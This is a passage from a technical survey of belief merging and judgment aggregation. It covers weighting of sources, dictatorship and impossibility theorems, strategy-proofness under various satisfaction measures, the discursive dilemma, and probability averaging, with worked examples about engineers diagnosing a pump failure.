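- WIC11: an agent's weight makes no difference when the agent is the only source.
- WIC12: if an agent's beliefs are consistent with the constraint, there is a weight large enough for the result to entail them.

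WIC12 comes close to guaranteeing that any agent could become a dictator if given enough weight. The weight needed may depend on the other agents' beliefs and on the constraint, but with finitely many worlds there are only finitely many cases. If the other agents' weights stay fixed, WIC9 implies that the largest weight needed in any of these cases is enough in all of them. The agent's beliefs then prevail whenever the constraint allows them. The agent may still not be a dictator, because WIC12 does not ensure that its fallback beliefs prevail when the constraint contradicts its belief base.

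These postulates leave the choice of weights to the user. An operator can satisfy all the postulates and still be inaccurate if it gives too much weight to a poor source.

Prioritised merging is stricter in that a more important piece of information prevails over any number of less important ones. Konieczny and Pino Pérez credit Delgrande, Dubois and Lang with showing that ordinary merging and repeated belief revision are the two extremes of this framework. In repeated revision, each new piece of information takes precedence over everything before it, much as the last agent does under the lexicographic operator.

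Delgrande, Dubois and Lang point out that recency alone does not justify such priority. If all the reports describe a world that isn't changing, there is no reason to trust the latest one most. The group should rank the reports by reliability, regardless of when they arrive. Their argument also applies to dictatorial operators that follow the last agent in the society, since an agent's position doesn't indicate how often the agent is right.

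Even an order based on reliability can be too strict. On a yes/no question, strict priority is optimal only if each source outweighs all the less reliable ones combined. Sources that are 80%, 70% and 60% reliable meet this condition, because the best one's odds of 4 exceed the others' combined odds of 3.5. A second 60% source raises the combined odds to 5.25, so the other three should overrule the best source when they all disagree with it.

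### When nobody knows who is reliable

Liberatore (2022) argues in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* that having no information about how reliable sources are differs from knowing that they are equally reliable. Two identical sensors in the same place are equally reliable, but two experts almost never are, even if we cannot tell which is better.

In Liberatore's example, two sources give penalties to three scenarios.

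| Scenario | First source | Second source | Total with equal weights | Total if the first counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the group believes B. If it knows that the first source is twice as reliable as the second, it leaves both B and C open. So a group that assumes equal reliability out of ignorance reaches a firmer conclusion than one that knows the sources' relative reliability. Liberatore considers this backwards. Learning something new can reasonably unsettle a belief, so the objection isn't decisive, but the belief in B does depend on an assumption for which the group has no evidence.

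Liberatore instead considers every possible assignment of weights and accepts only what holds under all of them. In the example, A wins if the second source is much more reliable, C wins if the first is, and B wins if they are similarly reliable, so the group leaves all three open. With the drastic distance, this method selects every world that satisfies a maximal set of compatible belief bases. For the engineers, these worlds are again 10, 11 and 01.

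A group may know that one source is fully reliable without knowing which one. Liberatore gives the example of a patient whose cardiologist, pulmonologist and allergist disagree. If the cause is heart disease, the cardiologist is probably right about everything, and the same goes for each of the other two if the cause lies in their field.

To model this, Liberatore gives one source enough weight to overrule all the others combined, lets the others break its ties, and repeats the process with each source in turn. The merged beliefs allow every world selected in any round. The result is a form of disjunctive merging. If every source's beliefs are consistent with the constraint, every selected world satisfies at least one source's beliefs.

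With Hamming distance, the group selects 10 when Ana or Ben has the large weight. When Carla has it, the group selects 11 from her two models, 11 and 01, because 11 is closer to Ana's and Ben's beliefs. The group therefore concludes that the pump failed, whichever engineer is reliable.

The operator as a whole has no dictator, even though each round has one, because it keeps only what holds in every round. Combining the selections from several rankings can violate ESF4, as with the rule that gave Ana and Carla blocking power. The group becomes more cautious but no longer has a single ranking.

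### Beliefs and goals

The same operators can merge goals instead of beliefs, with worlds as possible outcomes. The older postulates apply equally to both, but the argument for letting one source decide applies only to beliefs. Everaere and colleagues observe that a group can look for the true state of the world, but there is no true goal for it to find. Since a source can't be right about goals 90% of the time, log-odds weights have no meaning for them.

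In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, four co-owners of a block of flats are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent significantly. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rise in rent. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without a rise. Each distance below is the number of matters, out of the three facilities and the rent rise, on which an outcome differs from what an owner wants.

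| Outcome | Owners 1 and 2, each | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, rent rises | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Build only the tennis court | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Build only the car park | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Build nothing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Adding the distances selects the first outcome, which is the opposite of what the third owner wants on every point. The leximax operator produces a tie between building only the tennis court and building only the car park, and either choice differs from each owner's goals on at most two points. The group would build everything if the first owner were a dictator and nothing if the third were.

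No further evidence could show that one of these outcomes is correct. *On Egalitarian Belief Merging* suggests that majority operators suit the search for truth, while egalitarian operators suit goals, because everyone is more likely to support a fair result. Liberatore similarly treats equal weights as a reasonable default for preferences, where each member normally has an equal claim, but not for beliefs, where equal reliability is a factual assumption that may be false.

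Unequal weights can still be appropriate for goals, but they need a different justification. Everaere and colleagues interpret weights as reliability when merging beliefs and as importance or power when merging goals. Some participants may contribute more than others, and an owner who paid for the whole project might have a claim to decide what to build. That claim would rest on the payment, not on special knowledge.

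Real disputes often mix the two. The third owner opposes building partly because he believes any new facility will eventually raise the rent. A surveyor with an excellent record might deserve the final say on whether that is true, even against all four owners. That would not entitle the surveyor to decide whether a tennis court is worth a higher rent.

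## Dictators and agents who misreport their beliefs

Dictators also affect whether agents have a reason to report their beliefs honestly. An agent may care what the group believes because the group will act on it. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) describes three friends who agree to avoid the mountains in bad weather. If one of them, Pierre, believes the weather is bad, he may be tempted to misreport his other beliefs so that the group concludes the weather is bad.

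An agent manipulates an operator when a false report, given everyone else's reports, produces a result the agent prefers to the one an honest report would produce. An operator is strategy-proof if no agent can do this. Researchers disagree about which operators are strategy-proof mainly because they measure an agent's satisfaction with the result in different ways.

### A lie under the sum operator

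Suppose an inspection shows that the valve stuck (q). Ben then thinks the pump was fine, but the sum operator selects 11, so the group believes that both parts failed. Ben's true ranking is 10 > 01 > 11 = 00, but he can change the result by reporting 01 > 10 > 00 > 11.

| World | Ana | Carla | Ben, honest | Ben, lying | Sum, honest | Sum, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
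| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

World 01 now beats 11 by 4 to 3, so the group agrees with Ben. The lie carries no risk for him, because it changes only how the group orders these two worlds. If the inspection had found nothing, the group would still have selected 10, his actual belief.

An agent can also change the result with a smaller lie. *A weak version of Barberà-Kelly's Theorem* (Leal and Pino Pérez, 2017) gives an example in which three referees rank the possible decisions on a conference paper. The first ranks acceptance and revision equally, above rejection. The second prefers rejection, then revision, then acceptance, and the third prefers acceptance, then rejection, then revision. Acceptance and rejection tie with three points each, and the committee's policy is to reject the paper when this happens. If the first referee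 pretends to prefer acceptance to revision, acceptance gains a point and the committee accepts the paper.

### When a dictator removes the reason to lie

Under a strong dictator, no agent has an obvious reason to lie. Agents other than the dictator cannot affect the result, which is exactly what the dictator would believe alone.

A dictator in the weaker sense may still leave the other agents a reason to misreport their beliefs, because their reports can break the dictator's ties. Under the sum-pseudoprojective operator, Carla is the dictator and the sums in the table break her tie between 11 and 01, so Ben's lie works again. It works even without the inspection, because Carla ranks both 11 and 01 above 10.

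However, agents can break a dictator's ties without gaining a reason to lie. Under the lexicographic operator, Ben's report affects only the choice among worlds that Carla ranks equally. If he is honest, the group selects from his favourites among those worlds, so no false report could get him anything he ranks higher. The same is true of Ana, who chooses among the worlds that both Carla and Ben rank equally. The sum-pseudoprojective operator gives Ben a reason to lie because it uses the size of his margin, which he can exaggerate.

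### From single winners to sets of worlds

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voting rule is either manipulable or dictatorial if it always picks one winner from three or more options and every option can win. A dictator here is a voter whose favorite option, or one of their favorites if several tie, always wins.

A merging operator can select several worlds at once, so an agent needs a way to compare sets of worlds. A belief lifting extends an agent's ranking of worlds to a ranking of formulas, which may leave some formulas incomparable. The new ranking must agree with the original when each formula has only one model. Since a formula corresponds to its set of models, Leal and Pino Pérez work directly with sets. Their examples include the following liftings.

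- Kelly's lifting ranks set A at least as high as set B if every member of A ranks at least as high as every member of B.
- The possibilistic lifting compares only the best members of the two sets.
- The leximax-precise lifting compares the best members, then the next best, and so on. If one set runs out before any difference appears, it prefers that smaller set.

Leal and Pino Pérez focus on liftings with two properties. If an agent ranks w above v, adding w to {v} must make the set better, and adding v to {w} must make it worse. Kelly's lifting and the leximax-precise lifting have both properties. The possibilistic lifting lacks the second, because it ranks {w} and {w, v} equally.

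Even a strong dictator can have a reason to lie, depending on the lifting. If Carla reports her true ranking, the group selects both 11 and 01. If she pretends to rank 11 first, it selects only 11. Under Kelly's lifting this is no improvement, since she finds the two worlds equally plausible, but under the leximax-precise lifting she prefers the more definite result.

### Manipulation or a powerful agent

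Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez studied this problem for epistemic states in *Merging Epistemic States and Manipulation* (2021) and *On manipulation in merging epistemic states* (2023). The 2023 article proves that an operator satisfying some rationality conditions has a dictator, has a nominator, or is manipulable under every well-behaved belief lifting. A nominator can keep a favourite world possible in the merged result but may be unable to exclude the others.

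Leal and Pino Pérez had already proved a similar theorem for voting. Its conditions carry over to basic operators as follows.

- There are at least three agents and three worlds, and agents can report any ranking.
- The group always selects the top worlds in a group ranking, as every basic operator does.
- For each world, there is some profile in which the group ranks it strictly above all the others.
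- The lifting has both of the properties described above.

Under these conditions, either the operator is manipulable or some agent is what Leal and Pino Pérez call a weak dictator. For each world, a weak dictator has a report that guarantees that world is selected under any constraint that allows it. This power is closer to a nominator's than a dictator's.

The proof breaks the group's ties with a fixed order of worlds, which produces a rule with a single winner. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either some agent can manipulate this rule by lying, or some agent can make any world win. In the first case, the agent's lie changes the winner from v to a world w that they rank higher, and the same lie improves the original operator's result when the constraint allows only w and v. In the second case, the agent can always keep any world among those the original operator selects.

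#### Why a nominator is not always enough

One operator adopts the agents' ranking if they all report the same one, and otherwise ranks all worlds equally. Every agent is a nominator, because the group always selects at least one of that agent's favourites among the allowed worlds. No agent is a dictator in a group of two or more. The operator is strategy-proof under the possibilistic lifting, because an honest agent already gets a favourite selected and misreporting can't produce anything better.

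The operator is manipulable under a lifting with both properties. Suppose Ana and Ben merge their beliefs after learning that the pump failed. Their rankings differ, so the group leaves both 10 and 11 open. If Ana copies Ben's ranking, the group selects only 10, which she ranks above 11.

The four conditions above support the stronger conclusion that a strategy-proof operator must have a dictator. The proof uses a constraint that allows only w and v. An agent who ranks w above v likes {w} best, then {w, v}, then {v}.

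1. Suppose an agent switches between two rankings that both place w above v. The result cannot change, because the agent would then have a reason to report one ranking when the other was true. When nobody has ties, the result therefore depends only on how each agent orders w and v, as Independence requires.
2. Start with a profile in which the group selects only w, and change the agents' rankings one at a time so that each places w above v. The group must keep selecting only w, or the latest agent to change would gain by reporting their old ranking. Together with the first step, this gives the Pareto condition.
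3. The proof of the impossibility theorem also works if agents can report only strict rankings. There is therefore a dictator among profiles without ties.
4. Ties do not weaken this dictator. Suppose the dictator ranks w above v but the group selects v in some profile with ties. Give the dictator a strict ranking that keeps w above v, which by the first step changes nothing. Then give each of the others a strict ranking with v above w. None of these changes can remove v, because the agent would gain by undoing it. But the resulting profile has no ties, so the dictator should have excluded v.

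Having a dictator does not guarantee that an operator is strategy-proof. The sum-pseudoprojective operator, for example, has a dictator but is manipulable. *On manipulation in merging epistemic states* reaches a similar conclusion from a study of particular operators, most of which are manipulable. Having a dictator or nominator does not characterise strategy-proofness.

### Satisfaction based on belief bases

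Everaere and colleagues study agents who report only belief bases. Because these reports contain no ranking to extend, the researchers use three main indexes to measure an agent's satisfaction by comparing the merged result with the agent's true base K.

- The weak drastic index is 1 if the result is consistent with K, and 0 otherwise.
- The strong drastic index is 1 if the result entails K, and 0 otherwise.
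- The probabilistic index is the share of the result's models that are also models of K.

In the main example, the three friends are planning a holiday. Marie would accept a long trip to both the seaside and the mountains, a short trip to the mountains, or staying at home. Merging by adding Hamming distances selects the short trip to the mountains, staying at home, and a long trip to the seaside alone, which she does not want. If she hides her willingness to take the long trip to both places, the seaside trip is no longer selected. It had scored well partly because it differs from the long trip to both places in only one respect. Her strong drastic index rises from 0 to 1, and her probabilistic index from 2/3 to 1.

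The following table gives the conditions under which three operators are strategy-proof. A complete base is one with a single model.

| Operator | Weak drastic index | Strong drastic index | Probabilistic index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | always | always | always |
| Sum of Hamming distances | the agent's true base is complete, or there are two agents and no constraint | same as for the weak index | the agent's true base is complete |
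| Leximax of Hamming distances | not even with two agents, a complete base and no constraint | two agents, a complete base and no constraint | not even with two agents, a complete base and no constraint |

The drastic operator is safe from misreporting because a false report can only take support away from worlds the agent considers possible or give support to worlds the agent rules out. Complete bases are safe under the sum operator because of the triangle inequality. If an agent's only model is w, a lie adds at least as much to w's total distance as to any other world's, so it cannot improve w's ranking relative to another world.

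Under any distance-based operator, an agent cannot gain on these three indexes by claiming to believe less than they do. When distances are summed and either drastic index is used, an agent who can gain by lying can also gain by claiming that one of their own models is their only one. Marie, for example, could have said that she wanted only to stay at home.

None of these operators has a dictator, but the drastic operator's success is consistent with the theorem about powerful agents. The theorem assumes that agents can have any ranking, while these indexes distinguish only two levels, possible and excluded. If agents also care about their fallback beliefs, the drastic operator becomes manipulable too. Under the constraint q, the engineers' bases give 11 and 01 one supporter each, Carla in both cases. If Ben claims that 01 is his only model, the group selects 01 alone, which he ranks above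 11. The three indexes don't measure this gain, because Ben's true base contradicts q, so every possible result scores 0.

Everaere and colleagues also consider a Dalal index, which is higher when fewer atoms separate the agent's base from the result. It can distinguish between results that contradict the base. Under this index, neither the drastic operator nor either Hamming operator is strategy-proof, even for two agents with complete bases. But the index may not match an agent's fallback beliefs. For example, Ben's lie lowers the index, because 01 differs from 10 in two atoms, while 11 differs from 10 in only one.

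Haret and Wallner (2019), in *Manipulating Skeptical and Credulous Consequences when Merging Beliefs*, use satisfaction indexes that compare the atoms an agent accepts with those the group accepts. In their example, four agents choose who should receive an award, and a candidate receives it only if every selected world includes that candidate. One agent wants only candidate a to win. If it reports this honestly, b wins, but if it claims to support both a and c, those two win. The lie works under the sum of Hamming distances even though the agent's base is complete. With these indexes, nearly all the main operators are manipulable, even under restrictions that make them strategy-proof in the analysis by Everaere and colleagues.

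*Manipulability in logic-based fusion of belief bases* (2019) compares indexes with liftings and finds that, for operators that aggregate distances, manipulability by a lifting is in some cases more general than manipulability by an index.

### Satisfaction based on numerical ranks

Chopra and colleagues consider agents who assign penalties on a shared scale and are more satisfied the closer the group's penalties are to their own. For these agents, the max operator is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

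An agent who reports honestly brings the group's result as close as possible to its own beliefs on every world at once. If the agent's penalty for a world is the greatest, the group adopts it exactly. If another agent's penalty is greater, misreporting cannot lower the result and could only push it further away. Chopra and colleagues prove that abstaining doesn't help either. If one result counts as closer than another only when it is at least as close on every world, coalitions cannot gain by lying or abstaining.

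Two agents can assign similar penalties to worlds and still believe different things. Suppose both use a scale from 0 to 3 and give every world except w and v a penalty of 3.

| World | Agent 1, honest | Agent 1, lying | Agent 2 | Maximum, honest | Maximum, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| v | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If agent 1 is honest, the group believes that v is the actual world. If agent 1 exaggerates the penalty for v, the group believes that w is the actual world, as agent 1 does. Chopra and colleagues would count this as a worse result for agent 1, because the total difference between the group's penalties and agent 1's true penalties grows from 2 to 4.

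Everaere and colleagues attribute the favourable result to the shared scale, which they say lets these operators escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But the example also has a shared scale, and agent 1 can still manipulate the group's beliefs. Agents who care about which worlds the group selects have a reason to exaggerate the strength of their beliefs, so a strategy-proof operator has to ignore that strength.

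Everaere and colleagues also object to measuring satisfaction by closeness, because it treats an agent's ignorance as something to preserve. Suppose one agent believes only a and another believes only b. Merging their beliefs by summing Hamming distances gives a ∧ b. If the first agent instead claims to believe a ∧ ¬b, the result is just a. This matches its actual beliefs exactly, so closeness counts the manipulation as successful, even though the agent has lost the chance to learn b.

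## Dictators over yes/no judgments and probabilities

The impossibility theorem for merging applies to agents who rank possible worlds. Agents can also state their beliefs as yes/no answers to a list of questions, or as probabilities. Under comparable conditions, yes/no answers also lead to a dictator, but probabilities lead to a weighted average, so combining beliefs does not always require a dictator.

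### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three engineers answer three questions about the plant. Ana believes that only the pump failed, Eva believes that only the valve stuck, and Finn believes that both parts failed.

| | Pump failed (p) | Valve stuck (q) | Both (p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no |
| Eva | no | yes | no |
| Finn | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority accepts p and q and rejects their conjunction, which is called the discursive dilemma. Grandi and Endriss, in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, describe a court in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges may accept each condition while a majority finds the defendant not liable.

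Dietrich and List proved an Arrow-type theorem for yes/no judgments in 2007, and Dokow and Holzman proved another in 2010. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2023) gives a version with these premises.

- The list of propositions contains the negation, conjunction and disjunction of any propositions on it. It also contains more than one pair of a proposition and its negation whose truth is an open question.
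- Agents may give any complete and consistent set of answers, and the group's answers must be complete and consistent too.
- Consensus preservation: if all agents give the same answers, so does the group.
- Propositionwise independence: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the agents' answers on that proposition.

Every such rule has a strong dictator, an agent whose answers the group always adopts. A weaker dictator is impossible here because an agent who answers every question leaves no ties for others to break.

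The proof uses three propositions A, B and C, exactly one of which must be true. A coalition wins for a proposition if the group accepts it when exactly the members of that coalition do. Suppose coalition S accepts A, a separate coalition T accepts B, and everyone else accepts C. The group cannot accept both A and B, and it accepts A ∨ B exactly when it accepts one of them. So S and T together win for A ∨ B exactly when S wins for A or T wins for B, and they cannot both win.

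The empty coalition never wins, by consensus preservation and independence. Setting T to be empty therefore shows that S wins for A ∨ B exactly when it wins for A. The same holds for B, so the same coalitions win for every proposition. The whole society wins, so if we split it into its individual members, exactly one must win alone, and a coalition wins exactly when it includes that member.

The three questions in the dilemma do not satisfy the first premise, and a non-dictatorial rule is possible for them. The group could accept each of p, q and p ∧ q only when everyone does. This rule meets the other premises and rejects all three propositions in the engineers' case. But if we add the question whether at least one part failed, all three engineers answer yes, and the group can no longer reject both p and q. Dokow and Holzman's theorem then allows only dictatorial rules.

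### Two kinds of independence

Propositionwise independence differs from the merging theorem's Independence condition, which concerns pairs of worlds. The drastic operator, which selects the worlds that satisfy the most belief bases, satisfies Independence but violates propositionwise independence.

Suppose four engineers believe that only the pump failed and three that only the valve stuck. The drastic operator selects world 10, where the pump failed and the valve did not stick, so the group believes that the pump failed. Two of the four then come to believe that the valve stuck as well. World 10 now has two supporters, 11 has two and 01 has three, so the group believes that the pump was fine. The group's belief about the pump has changed although no engineer's has, which violates propositionwise independence. But the two engineers used to rank 10 above 01 and now exclude both, so the pairwise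 condition allows the reversal.

The drastic operator avoids a dictator by violating Standard Domain. Operators on yes/no judgments cannot avoid one this way, because Dietrich and List's theorem applies even if agents have no fallback beliefs.

### How merging avoids the dilemma

Merging operators select whole worlds, so their results are always consistent. For Ana, Eva and Finn, adding Hamming distances gives 11 a total of 2, compared with 3 each for 10 and 01, and 4 for 00. The group therefore believes that both parts failed, although only Finn does. If Eva switched to Ana's view, the operator would select 10 and the group would reject p ∧ q. The group's judgment on p ∧ q would change even though Finn is the only one who accepts it in either case, so the operator violates propositionwise independence.

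Everaere and colleagues argue that a group should give up this premise. In their example, six agents judge five atoms, a to e. The first four each think that only one atom is false (b, c, d and e respectively), and the other two think that only a is false. A majority accepts each atom, but everyone agrees that the five are not all true. The sensible compromise is to reject a, because it has the least support (4 to 2, compared with 5 to 1 for each of the others).

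Now suppose the first four agents think all five atoms are true and the other two think all five are false. The majority's answers are consistent, and the group should accept a. The votes on a are the same as before, but the drastic operator gives a different answer, which a rule that depends only on those votes cannot do.

Propositionwise independence also conflicts with ESF6, the postulate that compatible agents should pool their beliefs. Suppose two engineers know only that the pump failed, the valve stuck, or both, and a third knows only that the valve could not have stuck unless the pump failed. None of them has an opinion about the pump, but together their beliefs entail that it failed. If none of them knew anything, they would still have no opinion about the pump, but ESF6 would leave open whether it failed. So when agents may leave questions unanswered, no operator that satisfies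 ESF6 can satisfy propositionwise independence. This includes dictatorial operators such as the lexicographic one.

Voting on propositions makes the result depend on which questions the group asks. Everaere and colleagues consider four agents, each certain of a different world, who vote separately on 00, 01 and 10. Three of the four reject each, so the majority's answers imply 11. The fourth agent believes 11, although Everaere and colleagues say that every agent rejects it. If the group also votes on 11, the majority rejects that too, and its answers are inconsistent. Merging by summed Hamming distance leaves all four worlds possible, whichever questions the group asks.

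The difference disappears when the questions cover all the worlds. Each merging operator then corresponds to a judgment aggregation rule that may return several sets of answers, and vice versa. The rules that Everaere and colleagues recommend still violate Independence.

### Rules that respect every constraint

To study consistency in the dilemma, Grandi and Endriss treat p, q and p ∧ q as separate yes/no issues and express the logical connection between them as a constraint. Majority voting can break this constraint even when every agent satisfies it. They ask which rules preserve every constraint that all agents satisfy.

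Endriss (2011) states in *Binary Aggregation* that a rule respects every constraint if and only if it is a generalised dictatorship, meaning that it always copies the answers of some agent, who may be a different agent in each profile. Such a rule respects every constraint because each agent's answers satisfy the constraint. Conversely, if a rule returns answers that no agent gave in some profile, it violates the constraint that allows exactly the sets of answers in that profile, even though every agent satisfies it.

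The theorem does not use independence. Its rules are the representative-voter rules described earlier, which always follow some agent but need not have a dictator in the ordinary sense.

Merging operators avoid even this because they receive the constraint as an input, whereas the rules of Grandi and Endriss must work without it. Ana and Eva both believe that exactly one part failed, but merging their beliefs by adding Hamming distances leaves all four worlds tied. If the plant's log establishes that exactly one part failed, the operator selects only 10 and 01.

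The theorem also needs constraints that can distinguish any two results. *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation* (2019) describes a rule for combining databases that respects every first-order constraint but is not a generalised dictatorship. Endriss and Grandi give a similar example for graphs, in which the rule replaces one agent's graph with a different one that satisfies the same modal formulas.

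### A theorem for graphs

A graph is a set of points with arrows between some of them. A ranking of worlds is a graph with an arrow from w to v whenever w ranks at least as high as v. Endriss and Grandi prove a dictatorship theorem for graphs with at least three points. The theorem assumes that the group's graph includes every arrow that all agents include and no arrow that none of them includes. It also assumes that whether the group includes a given arrow depends only on which agents include it.

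The group's graph must also keep some property that all the agents' graphs have. The theorem applies if the property has three features.

- Accepting one arrow can force the acceptance of a neighbouring one. The same coalitions then win for every arrow between different points, much as power spreads from pair to pair in the merging theorem.
- Two arrows can force a third. The common members of two winning coalitions then form a winning coalition.
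- At least one of two arrows must be present. For any coalition, either its members or everyone else then wins.

Transitivity has the first two features, and completeness, which requires an arrow in at least one direction between any two points, has the third. Rankings are both transitive and complete, so they lead to a dictator. Without the third feature, the result is an oligarchy, in which the group includes an arrow between two different points exactly when every oligarch does.

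Endriss and Grandi derive Arrow's theorem as a special case and equate their independence condition with his. The two conditions are the same for strict rankings, but theirs is stronger when ties are possible. Suppose Carla is the dictator under the lexicographic operator, and Ben ranks w above v. Carla, but not Ben, ranks v at least as high as w whether she ties the two worlds or ranks v strictly higher. Yet the group ranks w above v in the first case and v above w in the second. Arrow's condition allows this difference, but theirs forbids it. Of the five dictatorial operators compared earlier, only the projective operator, which copies the dictator's ties, satisfies their conditions on the agents' actual rankings.

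### Judgments about what must be true

In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) ask whether a dictator still appears if agents judge only what must or may be true. In modal logic, "necessarily p" holds at a world if p holds at every world accessible from it. Nagai and Ono arrange worlds in a circle and build all the questions from one sentence p by repeating "necessarily".

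In a small example, four worlds are numbered 0 to 3, and each has access to the next. A starting world has access to 0 and 1. At the starting world, "necessarily p" means that p holds at 0 and 1, and "necessarily necessarily p" means that p holds at 1 and 2. With a third "necessarily", the judgment means that p holds at 2 and 3. Anyone who accepts the first and third judgments must accept the second.

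The discursive dilemma also arises in this setting. If one agent thinks p holds everywhere, another only at 0 and 1, and another only at 2 and 3, the majority accepts the first and third judgments but rejects the second. Nagai and Ono prove that on this and many larger circles, every rule satisfying two conditions has a strong dictator.

- Unanimity: the group accepts any judgment that all agents accept.
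- Positive-Negative Neutrality: if the agents who accept a judgment in one profile are exactly those who reject it in another, the group accepts it in the first exactly when it rejects it in the second.

The second condition is stronger than Independence, and the theorem would fail with Independence alone. For example, the group could accept each "necessarily" judgment only when every agent does. Its answers would be consistent because they would describe the case in which p holds exactly where all the agents think it does. This rule satisfies Unanimity and Independence without a dictator, but it treats yes and no differently.

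### Why probabilities allow averaging

Suppose two experts are certain that at least one part failed, and assign these probabilities.

| | First expert | Second expert | Equal weights | Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pump failed | 60% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Only the valve stuck | 30% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Both parts failed | 10% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| The pump failed, alone or not | 70% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

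In each column the last row is the sum of the first and third, as the laws of probability require. We can therefore average the experts' probabilities for each proposition separately and still get a coherent result. Taking the higher of the two probabilities for each proposition would give an incoherent result, because the first three rows would add up to 140%.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that a rule for merging probabilities must be a weighted average if the group's probability for each proposition depends only on the agents' probabilities for it and is 0 whenever theirs are all 0. The weights are fixed, never negative, and add up to 1. Like the theorem for yes/no judgments, this result requires more than one open question.

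The argument starts from the same equation as the proof for yes/no judgments. If A and B exclude each other, the group's probability for A ∨ B is the sum of its probabilities for A and for B. Setting everyone's probability for B to 0 shows that the rule must treat A ∨ B and A alike, and therefore all propositions alike. If f is the rule, and x and y list the agents' probabilities for A and B, then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Only weighted sums satisfy this equation and are never negative. The weights sum to 1 because the group must be certain of what is necessarily true.

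In the yes/no case, the group's answer must be 0 or 1 for every combination of the agents' answers. If two agents both had positive weight, a disagreement between them could produce a fraction, so one agent must have all the weight. With probabilities, fractions are allowed, so the weight can be divided.

In the discursive dilemma, if we read yes as 1 and no as 0, the averages for Ana, Eva and Finn are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for p ∧ q, which are coherent. But if the group then accepts every proposition with a probability above one half, it accepts p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), which are inconsistent. Averaging therefore avoids a dictator only if the group can leave its beliefs as probabilities.

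### Strategy-proofness brings the dictator back

The impossibility returns when agents may misreport their beliefs, as it did for merging. Dietrich and List call a rule non-manipulable if no agent can ever move the group's probability for any proposition toward their own by misreporting. This rules out even moves that overshoot the agent's own probability. The definition concerns opportunities to manipulate, so it doesn't depend on what agents want.

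Equal weighting fails this test. Suppose the first expert puts the probability that the pump fails at 70%, and the group's figure is 60%. The expert can raise the group's figure to 65% by reporting 80%.

Dietrich and List prove that if there is more than one open question and agents may report any coherent probabilities, every non-manipulable rule that preserves consensus has a strong dictator. Non-manipulability implies propositionwise independence, so the rule must be a weighted average. Non-manipulability also implies that if an agent comes to accept the group's probability, that probability must stay the same. An equally weighted average of two experts at 70% and 50% violates this requirement, because if the first expert moves to the group's 60%, the average falls to 55%. The only weights that prevent such changes are 1 for one agent and 0 for the rest.

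For a single yes/no question, three experts could avoid having a dictator by using the median of their probabilities, which none of them can pull closer to their own by misreporting. With three or more possible worlds, the medians may not add up to 1. For example, if each expert is certain of a different world, every median is 0.

### Sets of probabilities

Agents who are unsure which probabilities are right may report a set of them. Two papers from 2025 find dictators in this setting, but neither result closely matches the merging theorem.

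Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study agents who have tastes and beliefs, where each agent's beliefs are a set of probabilities. An agent judges one policy at least as good as another only if the first policy's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Under the key premise, Pareto\*, society may judge one policy at least as good as another only if at least one agent does.

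In their example, Ann and Bob both think that the probability of state A is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 units of utility in state A and −70 in state B, and the reverse for Bob, while the status quo gives each of them 0. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability of A is 80%, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20%. So neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, and by Pareto\* society must not either. But if society gives their utilities equal weight, the reform has an average utility of −20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever the probabilities.

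Kurata and Nakamura assume that tastes are diverse, meaning that for each agent there are two outcomes that everyone else finds equally good but that agent does not. If society also respects the ordinary Pareto principle, then either everyone whose tastes count has the same single probability distribution, or society adopts one agent's tastes and set of probabilities.

This dictator arises from mixing tastes with beliefs. Ann and Bob have opposite interests and agree only because they also rely on different probabilities. When Kurata and Nakamura apply Pareto\* only to policies on which tastes do not conflict, the dictator disappears. However one distribution is chosen from each agent's set, society's set must then contain some weighted average of those chosen. The theorem also takes the agents' preferences as given, so different profiles may have different dictators, which ESF-D does not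 allow.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider a single forecaster who reports a set of probability distributions to a decision-maker. The decision-maker treats the distributions as voters and combines their expected utilities to choose an action. The forecaster receives a share of the resulting utility. They show that if the decision-maker announces a rule that respects unanimity among the distributions, truthful reporting cannot be strictly best for the forecaster in every case.

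A fixed weighted average counts as a dictatorship in this setting. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%, and the decision-maker gives the two ends equal weight. The dictator is the distribution that gives rain a 60% chance, which belongs to the reported set. Reporting exactly 60% leads to the same action and payment as reporting the range, so the forecaster has no reason to reveal the range. Singh and colleagues restore truthful reporting by having the decision-maker draw the weights at random after the report. This works only if each distribution has its own best action and every choice of weights is possible.

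### What each independence condition ignores

| Agents report | What the group may use | What it must ignore | Result, given the other premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | each agent's order of the two worlds | where other worlds stand, and so any sign of how strong a comparison is | a dictator, whose ties others may break |
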